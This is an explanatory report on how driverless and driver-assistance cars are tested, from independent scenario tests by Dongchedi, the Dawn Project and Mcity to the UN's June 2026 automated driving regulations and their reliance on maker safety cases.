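A car may pass a scenario on one run and fail it on the next. If it fails one run in five, a tester who runs the scenario once has an 80% chance of missing the problem. That chance falls to 51% with three runs and 4% with 14.

A tester with time for only 30 runs has to choose between repeats and new scenarios. Thirty different scenarios give the best estimate of how often the car fails across the list, because repeating one scenario reveals little about the others. But only repeats can show whether a failure is typical. A reasonable compromise is to run each scenario once and then repeat every failure about ten times. The first failure still counts, even if the car passes all the repeats.

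Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, tested Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco by repeatedly stepping into a marked crosswalk to see whether an approaching car would stop. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, he tried more than 20 times, and the cars stopped about three times in ten. He varied the traffic and the number of people crossing but couldn't work out what made the difference. If he had tried only once, he would have had about a 30% chance of seeing the car stop and thinking that all was well. Even 20 tries give only a rough estimate, since six stops out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 54%.

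Fowler and Waymo disagreed about what should count as a pass. Waymo said its cars look for signs that a pedestrian means to cross, such as forward motion, and may not stop if cars alongside don't yield. Fowler had stopped after one step, so the software may have classified him as waiting. He replied that California law requires cars to stop for anyone in a crosswalk, and Koopman agreed that they should. The test is good evidence that the cars often didn't yield at that crosswalk, but it doesn't show that they would have hit him. Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk* points out that the road has a 35 mph speed limit, so other testers should not copy the method.

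### Dongchedi's tests of 36 cars

In July 2025, the Chinese car site Dongchedi published one of the largest independent tests of driver assistance so far. The site belongs to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, according to Profit's *Tesla beats Chinese rivals in assisted driving test* (2025). Electrek's *A Chinese real world self driving test* (2025) describes how Dongchedi's staff closed a real highway for several days and set up hazards such as roadworks at night and sudden lane changes. Visor's *Just how good are driver-assistance systems really?* gives the speed as around 120 km/h. A second test covered city streets. All the cars had driver assistance, so the results are not evidence about driverless cars.

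*Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response* (Luo, 2025) describes a test of 36 models in 15 scenarios, six on the highway and nine in the city. Each car had one attempt at each scenario. The average pass rate was 35.74%, and no car passed all 15 scenarios. On the highway, 15 models failed all six scenarios. When a child-sized target ran into the road in the city, 58% of the cars stopped in time.

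Accounts differ on the number of runs. Visor counts 216 on the highway (36 cars times six scenarios), but ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi’s ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025) gives 183. Supercar Blondie's *Huge Chinese self-driving test puts 26 cars including Teslas through 234 simulations* counts only 26 cars in the city. A published table of every run would have resolved these differences.

Critics said Dongchedi had not controlled the conditions well enough, and alleged that people had interfered with some runs or blocked sensors. Dongchedi replied that every car had faced the same standard conditions and that the results applied only to those scenarios. The criticism about conditions is serious at this speed. A car at 120 km/h covers 3.3 metres in a tenth of a second, so a small error in the timing of a hazard could turn a pass into a failure.

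The makers' public responses largely reflected their results. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, celebrated "the top results", and a manager at GAC Toyota advertised that one of its cars had passed seven of the nine city scenarios. The alliance of brands backed by Huawei, whose cars had done less well, acknowledged the test but declined to comment. A manager at Voyah, which had no car in the test, called for mandatory national standards.

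Dongchedi said it didn't intend to rank the cars, but readers ranked them anyway. Some of the differences are too large to be luck. Both Teslas passed five of the six highway scenarios. If each had only the overall 36% chance of passing each scenario, the probability that both would pass at least five would be less than one in 1,000. Smaller differences mean much less. In the city, Tesla's Model X passed eight of nine scenarios and its Model 3 passed five. Two equally good cars would differ by at least that much about 29% of the time.

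A simple pass or fail can also hide how a car avoided a crash. Supercar Blondie reported that, at a roundabout, 11 cars hit mannequins, six kept circling, and the Model 3 avoided a crash only by driving into the bicycle lane. The tester should write a rule before the run for whether that counts as a pass.

### A school bus test by Tesla's critics

On 12 June 2025 in Austin, Texas, the Dawn Project, which campaigns against unsafe software, and two protest groups put a Tesla Model Y through the same scenario eight times. Streetsblog USA's *Are Tesla's First Robotaxis Safe For U.S. Roads?* (2025) describes how they parked a school bus a few hundred yards ahead of the car. As the car accelerated to 25 mph, the bus driver switched on the red lights and extended the stop arm, and a volunteer put a child-sized dummy into the car's path. The car passed the bus and hit the dummy every time.

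If the runs were independent, eight failures out of eight put the true failure rate for that exact arrangement at 69% or higher, with 95% confidence. NewsNation's *Safety concerns emerge as Tesla robotaxis prepare for launch* counted only six runs, which would still put the rate above 60%, so the failure was clearly not a fluke.

The fairness of each part of the test matters more. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that the dummy came out from behind a parked car and that the Tesla braked too late. At 25 mph, a driver who takes 0.75 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 19 metres to stop. If the dummy appeared closer than that, hitting it proves little about the car's reactions. Driving past the bus is much stronger evidence, because the bus was visible from far away and the car should have stopped for it even if no dummy had appeared.

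Engadget's *Tesla blows past stopped school bus and hits kid-sized dummies* calls the organisers anti-Tesla groups. They had reason to expect a failure, since Dan O'Dowd of the Dawn Project had already run dozens of similar tests. Because they hand-picked the scenario, the test can't show how often the car fails overall, but the failure was still real. The scenario was also plausible. HotHardware's *Tesla Fails School Bus Test In Disturbing Fashion* reports that in 2023 a Tesla reported to be driving itself passed a stopped school bus in North Carolina and seriously injured a child.

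The campaigners presented the test as a warning about Tesla's driverless taxis, which were about to start service in Austin. But according to The Dawn Project (2025), the car they tested ran version 13.2.9 of Full Self-Driving, which in private cars is a driver assistance system. The robotaxis may have used different software, so the test justified asking Tesla about them but did not show how they would behave.

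O'Dowd also said that Waymo had not had this kind of trouble with school buses. He may have been right in June, since Waymo did not release the update that made its cars drive past stopped buses until August.

### A procedure for a small test

Most of these disputes concern matters that a tester can settle beforehand. Suppose a consumer group wants to test how a car responds to hidden pedestrians:

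1. Ask the maker for a precise claim. It might be that by day, on dry city streets at up to 40 km/h, the car stops for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle whenever a competent driver could. If the maker won't make a claim, the tester can use its advertising or manual.
2. Choose scenarios that are both severe and plausible. Crash records can supply the types, such as a child running out from behind a van. The tester then draws the exact speeds and distances at random and keeps them secret until the test.
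3. Write down the pass mark, the number of runs and the rule for repeats. This prevents anyone from stopping at a convenient moment or deciding afterwards that swerving into a bicycle lane was acceptable.
4. Vary each scenario slightly. A different coat, van or starting point can reveal the kind of fragile braking that Palao and colleagues found.
5. Record the software version, settings, weather and tyre condition. Turn off automatic updates if possible, and check the version again at the end.
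6. Film the road, the dashboard and the driver's hands and feet, and inspect the sensors before each run. This would answer most accusations of interference.
7. Send the maker the data before publication and give it a fixed time to reply. The maker may know that a warning light meant a faulty camera. It should be able to correct mistakes but not to veto the result.
8. Publish every run, including failed set-ups and the reasons for excluding them, along with the maker's reply.

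If the group draws 30 scenarios and the car passes them all, it can report that the car passed but could still fail up to 9.5% of the time in this kind of situation. If the car fails six, its failure rate is probably between about 8% and 39%. The group can then reject a claim of near-perfect performance but can't say whether this car is better than one that failed four.

### The Mcity Safety Assessment Program

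Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, has a more thorough procedure, the two-part one used to test Autoware. It began as a concept for a voluntary test, which Mcity (2019) proposed after a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

In the first part, which uses set scenarios, Liu and colleagues judge whether a collision is avoidable before the car moves. For a cut-in, they calculate how hard the car must brake to avoid a collision and compare this with how hard human drivers braked in 11,701 recorded cut-ins. They discard cases that need almost no response or more braking than any recorded driver managed. They sort the rest into three levels of risk, the hardest of which requires stronger braking than 99% of the drivers used.

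Each case gets three runs, and one collision is enough to fail it. For Autoware.Universe, the 14 scenarios contained 723 cases, and it failed 224 of them (31%). The results were most useful in detail:

- It passed all 50 cases with a pedestrian at a crosswalk but failed 26 of 33 in which the pedestrian crossed elsewhere.
- It failed all 51 cases in which an oncoming vehicle drifted into its lane.
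- It failed only 7 of 46 cases in which a vehicle going the same way left its lane.

Liu and colleagues gave the software the exact positions of other road users, so these failures were in its decisions and braking, not in its detection of those road users.

The programme's overall pass mark is very strict, because a car that fails any one scenario fails the whole programme. Running each of the 723 cases three times makes 2,169 runs, so a car with a one-in-1,000 chance of crashing in each run would fail the programme 89% of the time. This strictness helps find faults, but a regulator or rating programme would probably want to retest an isolated failure before rejecting a car.

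Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla Model 3 on the track, using version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving. It passed all ten tests, five with a vehicle turning across its path and five with a child dummy crossing the road. The Model Y in Austin had a newer version and hit a child dummy every time. The results are compatible, because the Austin test involved a school bus and a different street, and perhaps much less room to stop. But a buyer who had seen only one of the tests would be badly misled.

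Mcity's directors write in The Hill's *Autonomous vehicles should have to pass a driver’s test* that they have also put a range of commercial systems through the first part of its test and found several deficiencies that required software changes. They don't name the systems or the deficiencies. Such testing can make cars safer, but passengers can't use it to compare companies if the results aren't published by name.

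### Access to the car

What a tester can learn depends heavily on access to the vehicle and its software.

| Access | What it allows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the car on a public road | Simple tests without the maker's permission | Little control, and danger to other people |
| A bought or rented car | Any track test, without warning the maker | Causes are hard to find, and software may change |
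| A car on loan from the maker | Track tests of vehicles that are not on sale | The maker can prepare the car or set conditions |
| A simulator interface to the software | Thousands of runs, including dangerous ones | Results depend on the simulator, and the maker may see the scenarios |
| Internal records | Causes, near misses and the number of encounters | The tester relies on the maker to supply complete records |

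Buying a car gives the tester the most independence. AMCI Testing, an American firm that evaluates vehicles, drove more than 1,000 miles to evaluate Tesla's Full Self-Driving, according to CCJ's *Tesla’s Full Self-Driving shows progress but safety and navigation concerns linger*. The firm was highly impressed by it in good conditions but found basic problems with route planning, and planned to test the system in rain and fog next. A drive of this length is good for judging everyday behaviour but too short to measure how often the car would hurt someone, because at the human benchmark rate the chance of an injury crash in 1,000 miles is about 0.4%.

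Robotaxis are harder to test because nobody outside the company can buy one, choose its software version or take it to a track, and a passenger can't set its speed. A tester who borrows one may also need the company to make a detailed map of the track, and the car may get help from a remote assistant during a run. Some robotaxis don't let a human take over in the usual way. Tesla put its Cybercab into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) notes that it has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals.

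Outsiders therefore depend on the company's consent or on what they can film in the street. In 2023, May Mobility lent Mcity a vehicle identical to the shuttles it planned to run in Detroit for several months of testing, according to the University of Michigan's *Automated shuttle planned for Detroit starts safety testing at Mcity* (2023). School Transportation News reported that Waymo brought two cars to a joint test with school buses, and a school official supplied seven buses from different manufacturers.

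Evidence from the street can still prompt an investigation. In September 2026, a member of the public petitioned NHTSA over Tesla robotaxis that allegedly broke speed limits in active school zones, and linked to three videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records that the agency opened a review on 9 October. The videos can prove that a car broke the limit if they show its speed and that the school zone was active. NHTSA would need Tesla's records to find out how often this happens across a fleet of about 1,000 cars.

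An independent tester can also study crash reports without having a car. The IIHS comparison of Waymo with human drivers is far better evidence of overall safety than tests of a few dozen scenarios, but it can't show what a car would do in a situation the car has rarely encountered.

### When the car avoids the test

Even with full access, a tester may find that a cautious car never gets into the planned conflict. *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems* (Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) describes how this happened when Waymo's engineers put their own car through driver assistance tests from Euro NCAP and NHTSA.

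In one test, a child dummy runs out from behind two parked cars. The dummy needs a run-up, so it starts to the side of the parked cars, where Waymo's sensors detected it. The car tracked the dummy and slowed down before it emerged. The car also slowed for the parked cars and for a junction further on. In a similar test, its sensors detected a cyclist over the tops of the parked vehicles, between them and underneath them.

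The engineers changed the tests until an emergency developed:

- They added more parked vehicles, including a taller one in the cyclist test, and blocked the gaps underneath.
- They covered the signs on the track and removed a side road and a stop sign from the car's map, so that it would keep up its speed.
- When a car ahead had to swerve around a stationary one, they replaced it with a taller vehicle that Waymo's sensors could not see over.
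- They reduced the gap in a cut-in test from 7.5 metres to 6 and then 3.

The car touched nothing in any test, with or without the changes. Schnelle and colleagues concluded that testers must change driver assistance protocols before applying them to a driverless car. They recommended a programme of simulation and road testing like Waymo's.

Waymo has an interest in concluding that track tests by outsiders are of limited use, and its own engineers chose, changed and ran the tests behind that conclusion. Their account of the practical problems is still convincing, because it is specific and another tester with a similar car could check it. They also give a good reason not to rely on track tests alone. The equipment limits how fast and how hard a dummy car can move, and they calculated that none of the car-to-car tests was likely to cause severe injuries even if the self-driving car did not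 react.

Independent track tests can still be worthwhile despite these difficulties. A good driver slows down early for a hidden child, so the unmodified run gave a useful result, and a tester should score it as a success. A fair test also needs the changed run, which measures how well the car responds when caution has not been enough.

A tester should create the second kind of run by limiting what the car can detect in ways that also occur on real streets, such as by parking a lorry at the kerb. Editing the map is less fair because it gives the car false information about the road and lets the maker influence the result. Schnelle and colleagues warn that a special map could distort a test, even by accident. A stretch of track without a junction would be better than an edited map.

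Timing is also difficult, because the tester doesn't control the car's speed. Schnelle and colleagues suggest using the car's planned path to decide when the dummy should move. This would make runs more repeatable, but the tester would depend on data from the maker. Mcity avoided this in its Tesla test by using a satellite positioning receiver on the car to report its position and speed. The robots under the dummies adjusted their movements to match, and the test system sent nothing to the car.

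A test can hide the benefit of driving slowly, depending on when the tester triggers the hazard. Suppose a child steps out from behind a lorry when the car is 15 metres away, and the car takes 0.75 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². At 40 km/h, it needs 18.6 metres to stop and hits the child at about 24 km/h. A car that had slowed to 20 km/h needs only 6.7 metres and stops in time. But if the tester waits until the slower car is 6 metres away, that car will also hit the child. The result shows how the car brakes in an emergency, but a tester who counts it as an ordinary failure penalises the car for a danger that its caution had nearly removed.

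The tester can avoid this by fixing the child's movement in advance and giving every car the same scene. If a car avoids a crash, the tester records that and makes the scene harder in steps, stopping before it becomes so hard that a reference driver arriving at a sensible speed would crash. The published result should show the hardest step each car passed and how fast it was going when the child appeared. A reader can then tell a car that reacts quickly from one that had already slowed down.

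## How approval rules use scenario tests

An approval authority decides whether a vehicle may go on the road, whereas a rating programme such as Euro NCAP helps buyers choose between cars that are already legal to sell. The authority can set fixed tests with pass marks, or ask the maker for a safety case and check it through audits, sample tests and monitoring in service. Most rules combine the two approaches, but the United Nations rules adopted in June 2026 rely much more on the safety case.

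### Fixed tests and safety cases

A fixed test for the cut-in might require an ADS travelling at 30 m/s to avoid a car that enters its lane 16 metres ahead at 20 m/s on a dry road. Any competent laboratory could run the test, every maker would face the same requirement, and a failure would be hard to dispute. But a maker could tune its software to that gap, just as some carmakers strengthened only the side of the car that IIHS tested. The ADS might then pass at 16 metres but fail at 22 metres in low sun.

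A safety case for the same situation has three parts:

- **Claim:** within its ODD, the ADS avoids every cut-in collision that a competent and careful driver would avoid.
- **Argument:** the tests cover the kinds of cut-in that occur there, and the simulator is accurate close to the limit of braking.
- **Evidence:** simulation results, track runs that check the simulator, and recordings from the road.

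This approach can cover low sun, software updates and remote assistants, which a short list of tests would probably leave out. Its weakness is that the maker chooses the evidence.

Suppose a maker runs 1,000 randomly drawn scenarios in 20 groups of 50, and the ADS fails 2% of them. Each group has a 36% chance of containing no failure (0.98⁵⁰), so about seven groups will be clean. If the maker submits only those seven, the authority receives 350 scenarios without a failure, and the rule of three seems to put the failure rate below 0.9%. Every submitted result is genuine, and the maker might justify leaving out the other 13 groups by saying that they used an old simulator or fell outside the ODD.

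The authority would not discover this by repeating the submitted scenarios, because the ADS does pass them. If it instead drew 30 scenarios from the missing groups, where the ADS fails about 3%, it would have roughly a 60% chance of finding a failure. A better approach would be to ask for a complete record of the maker's tests and the plan written before testing began.

A maker can select its assumptions in the same way. If it assumes that the reference driver reacts slightly more slowly, a collision that would have counted as a failure can count as excusable, and either reaction time can look reasonable in a long document.

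| | Fixed tests | Audited safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the scenarios | The regulator | Mostly the maker |
| How to satisfy it on paper | Tune the vehicle to the listed tests | Select favourable evidence and assumptions |
| Best protection | Random or undisclosed variations | Complete test records, and extra scenarios chosen by the authority |
| Main cost | The list needs regular replacement | The authority needs experts who can challenge the maker |

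Fixed tests are still useful as a minimum standard. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, surveyed 2,130 US adults about a "vision test" for self-driving cars, which would check that they detect people and objects as well as a human driver does. Of those surveyed, 59% strongly supported the idea and another 20% somewhat supported it. An ADS that fails such a test needs repair, however good its safety case looks, but passing would be much weaker evidence that it is safe.

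### From lane keeping to a general rule

UN Regulation 157 covers only lane keeping on motorways, so many of its requirements could be numerical. A robotaxi in a city meets too many kinds of situation for numerical requirements alone to be enough.

In *Certification of AVs*, Balcombe (2020) presented an early proposal that makers simulate every database scenario relevant to their operational design domain (ODD), and asked whether countries should share one database. The proposal would have extended the fixed-test model to thousands of published scenarios, which makers could have tuned their cars to pass.

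The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations developed a broader approach called the New Assessment/Test Method. It combines a catalogue of scenarios with five "pillars": simulation, track tests, road tests, audits and in-service monitoring. Each pillar can make up for a weakness in another. For example, track tests can reveal that a simulated car brakes better than the real one, and road tests can turn up situations missing from the catalogue.

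The forum adopted updated guidelines for the method in June 2023. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving (NATM) Guidelines* (2023), the chair of the responsible working party described this work as "pre-regulatory", so it was not yet binding. Slides from DG GROW, the European Commission's industry department, show that the binding texts were to build on further recommendations approved in June 2024.

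### The two regulations of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the forum adopted two texts with largely the same technical requirements. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, in which one country's authority approves a type of vehicle and the other countries applying the regulation recognise that approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States and China. Each member has to write this regulation into national law. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a country can then use either official approval or self-certification by manufacturers.

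GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that the United States, China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and eight other members voted for the global regulation. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. Under a treaty notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), the countries in the 1958 agreement have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect when that period ends, so 30 January 2027 is the earliest likely date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the rules would enter into force in about a month, but the treaty notice is the better authority. The notice puts the number 185 in square brackets, which the forum's later documents omit.

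In March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the forum's drafting group said the new rules rely more on the maker's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

### What the maker has to show

Under the regulations, an ADS must be free from unreasonable safety risk and drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, authorities first check the maker's safety management system, the procedures the company uses to handle risk from development until long after deployment. An auditor might ask who can stop a software release, or how a report of a car passing a school bus reaches the engineers.

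Such an audit can become a check on documents. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists changes that experts proposed in July 2026 to the draft guidance for the two regulations. One would replace a sentence that expected makers to actively develop staff competence through structured training with wording that concerns only "the existence and maintenance" of training plans. Another would change "effective communication channels" to "communication channels". The stated aim was to streamline the text. An auditor who followed only the new wording could accept a training plan that nobody uses, though other parts of an audit may still test whether the procedures work.

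The maker must also submit a safety case, which the law firm Sidley calls the draft's "center of gravity" in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The safety case must draw on simulation, track tests and real-world driving, and the maker must show that its test tools are credible, for example by comparing simulated and real braking near the limit. The authority then judges whether the tools suit the claims that depend on them.

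It is still difficult to decide how accurate a simulation must be. At a workshop on letting simulation replace physical tests in other UN rules, Britain and the European Commission offered a proposal based on No. 185. GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels, safety margins and the qualifications of the authorities among the issues left open. These issues affect results, because even a small tolerance on simulated braking can let a car pass tests it would fail on the road.

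Makers also have considerable freedom to interpret the "competent and careful" driver standard. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal that makers explain how they apply it, with no approach presumed better. A maker might use a reference driver or assess behaviour in some other way. Consumer Reports objects that comparison with a hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria.

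Some flexibility is reasonable, since the reference drivers in Regulation 157 did not match real people well even on motorways. But two makers could meet the same legal standard while assuming driver reaction times half a second apart. An authority can limit this by asking every maker to repeat the analysis with a faster-reacting driver and report how many excused collisions become failures.

Definitions also affect which scenarios a safety case must cover. In May 2026, the working party considered a proposal from the advocacy group Sentient Futures to count animals as "other road users". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the draft already listed animal behaviour in as much detail as pedestrian and cyclist behaviour. Some experts asked whether the new definition would oblige a car to respond to insects, and the working party postponed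 the question.

### Who chooses the authority's tests

The authority can also carry out what the regulations call confirmatory testing. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed an explanation of the relevant paragraph, which GlobalAutoRegs has summarised. Under this proposal, the assessor selects scenarios based on the ODD, the system's design and the claims in the safety case. The tests may be run in simulation, if the tools can handle them, and may cover conditions inside the ODD, at its edge or beyond it.

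SAE International proposed wording, reported by GlobalAutoRegs, that would narrow the purpose of these tests to verifying that the maker's own testing was accurate, except for road tests that nobody could repeat exactly. This would catch a maker that invented its results, but not the maker in the earlier example, whose 350 results were all genuine.

Another SAE proposal would let an assessor who notices a gap in the evidence name the missing scenarios and ask the maker for more tests "under agreed upon protocols", as GlobalAutoRegs describes it. The assessor could also vary the starting conditions or the weather. An assessor reviewing Waymo's library, for example, would have had good reason to request more tests of the unfamiliar ways that vehicles left parking spaces and driveways.

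Under this procedure, however, the maker would still produce the additional evidence, and agreeing on a protocol gives it time to prepare. That is fair when the authority wants to know whether the company can investigate a weakness. To find out how the ADS handles something new, the assessor should withhold a few scenarios until the day of the test. The Commission's explanation is consistent with this because it lets the assessor select the scenarios.

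Confirmatory tests can expose a bad safety case. But even a well-designed set of tests is usually too small to show that failures are rare, so a good safety case is still needed.

Much therefore depends on the individual authority, especially under No. 185, where one approval can give access to many markets. A maker could apply to whichever authority scrutinizes applications least. The guidance document should reduce the differences between authorities, but GlobalAutoRegs notes that it creates no new obligations, and it isn't final. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) describes a plan to present it to the forum in November 2026 and possibly adopt it in March 2027, after the regulation's earliest likely start date.

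In September 2026, Britain submitted a paper identifying requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no specific provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions that have no matching requirement. Britain asked whether to align, simplify or remove the section on assessment. A manufacturer has less reason to work hard on a requirement if no authority has clear instructions to check it.

The European Union's law for approving fully automated vehicles already gives authorities a more definite role. According to its preamble, the law supplements performance requirements and tests with the maker's documentation because automated driving systems are so complex. It also sets parameters for the traffic scenarios that both makers and authorities use. Guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, JRC (2025), covers the tests that the approval authority itself conducts. A maker would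 find it harder to get an unsafe vehicle approved under this combination than under documentation or tests alone, provided that it cannot predict the exact tests.

### Reports from vehicles in service

The maker still has duties after approval under the UN rules. Consumer Reports describes three kinds of report in the draft: prompt notification of critical events, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on broader trends. The vehicle must also carry a data recorder. These duties matter because an approval based on one version of the software is weaker evidence about the next, as Waymo's August 2025 release showed.

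Crash reports alone are too rare and arrive too late to reveal most problems, so authorities are also considering measures of near misses. In October 2026, the European Commission presented a study of two such measures, using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large American study of human drivers. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is no better than chance (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A score of 0.883 means that the measure would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time.

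These measures are useful for choosing which recordings to review, but most of the alarms could still be false because normal driving is far more common than crashes. The measures can also miss failures, since a car may keep a perfect distance from the vehicle ahead and never detect a cyclist beside it.

Consumer Reports wants American reports to include the distance driven with the ADS engaged, whether the car was outside its ODD, and whether it used remote assistance. Information about remote assistance would have helped investigators distinguish the school bus incident of 12 January, in which a remote assistant gave a wrong answer, from incidents that the software alone caused. Britain has separately suggested that the UN group consider rules for when a car doesn't receive expected remote support.

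GlobalAutoRegs reports that the forum plans at least two rounds of amendments to the regulations, with the last drafts due by January 2029. One subject is end-to-end driving systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting sensor data to choosing the car's path. Japan has warned that these systems' failures are difficult to reproduce and trace to a cause. This would make careful repairs harder and make a safety case depend more on tests of the whole system. The forum's working party has also set up a task force on exchanging scenario-relevant information, which revives part of the earlier idea of a shared database.

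The FIA, an international federation of motoring clubs, supports the regulations. In the FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), its advocacy director, Stefano Ammirati, describes them as the beginning of an evolving framework, not "the definitive validation of this technology", and expects the true test to come from operational experience. That is a sensible view of rules that depend so much on monitoring, but it means that passengers and other road users will help to supply the evidence.

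### The United States, China and the United Kingdom

The three countries below supported the global regulation, but the UN votes did not create a common approval system. The countries differ in what happens before a driverless car enters service.

| Country | Must anyone outside the company run scenario tests first? | Are the results published? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No federal requirement | There are no required test results to publish, but NHTSA releases crash reports |
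| China | Not specified in China's statements to the UN forum | Not specified there either |
| United Kingdom | The government must authorise the vehicle, but the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves detailed requirements to regulations | Also depends on those regulations |

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA mostly intervenes once vehicles are on the road, through investigations and recalls. The standards mainly concern the vehicle and its equipment. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes a review of how 81 of the standards apply to automated vehicles and other new designs. In 2026, NHTSA proposed that cars without manual controls no longer need a gear-position display, which has no purpose without a driver. That change has no bearing on whether the software can handle a cut-in.

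The American vote for Global Technical Regulation No. 26 does not change this by itself. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says that each country is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of the text, and must notify the forum if it decides it cannot. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and advanced testing methods. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027. States can impose their own conditions, as California did when it barred Waymo's cars from freeways.

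If the United States adopted the safety case without an outside check, it could combine the weaknesses of both systems, because the maker would choose the evidence and also judge whether it was good enough. Consumer Reports warns that the safety case could become "a documentation exercise" and asks for independent assessment, either by NHTSA or by outside experts. Independent assessment is the most important change American regulators could make to the UN model, because they now have no approval authority to question the maker before deployment.

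China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the country's regulation builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions. These could mean more fixed tests, which would make results easier to compare but give manufacturers more tests to tune their cars to. She did not make clear who would run the tests.

Britain's 2024 Act also compares automated vehicles with careful and competent human drivers, so it fits well with the UN standard. In *UN automated driving regulation*, Gardner (2026) expects the new rules to help bring automated vehicles to British roads by providing a uniform approach to safety and approval.

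Britain and its approval authority have also explored whether an ADS could receive approval separately from the vehicle. A supplier could then sell one approved system to several carmakers without repeating the whole assessment. Their paper also lists drawbacks: requirements are hard to divide between the companies, legal responsibility could become unclear, and one company might withhold information from the other. In the cut-in scenario, for example, the supplier may know how quickly its software reacts, but the carmaker knows how hard the vehicle can brake, and the authority needs both figures to work out which collisions the car can avoid.
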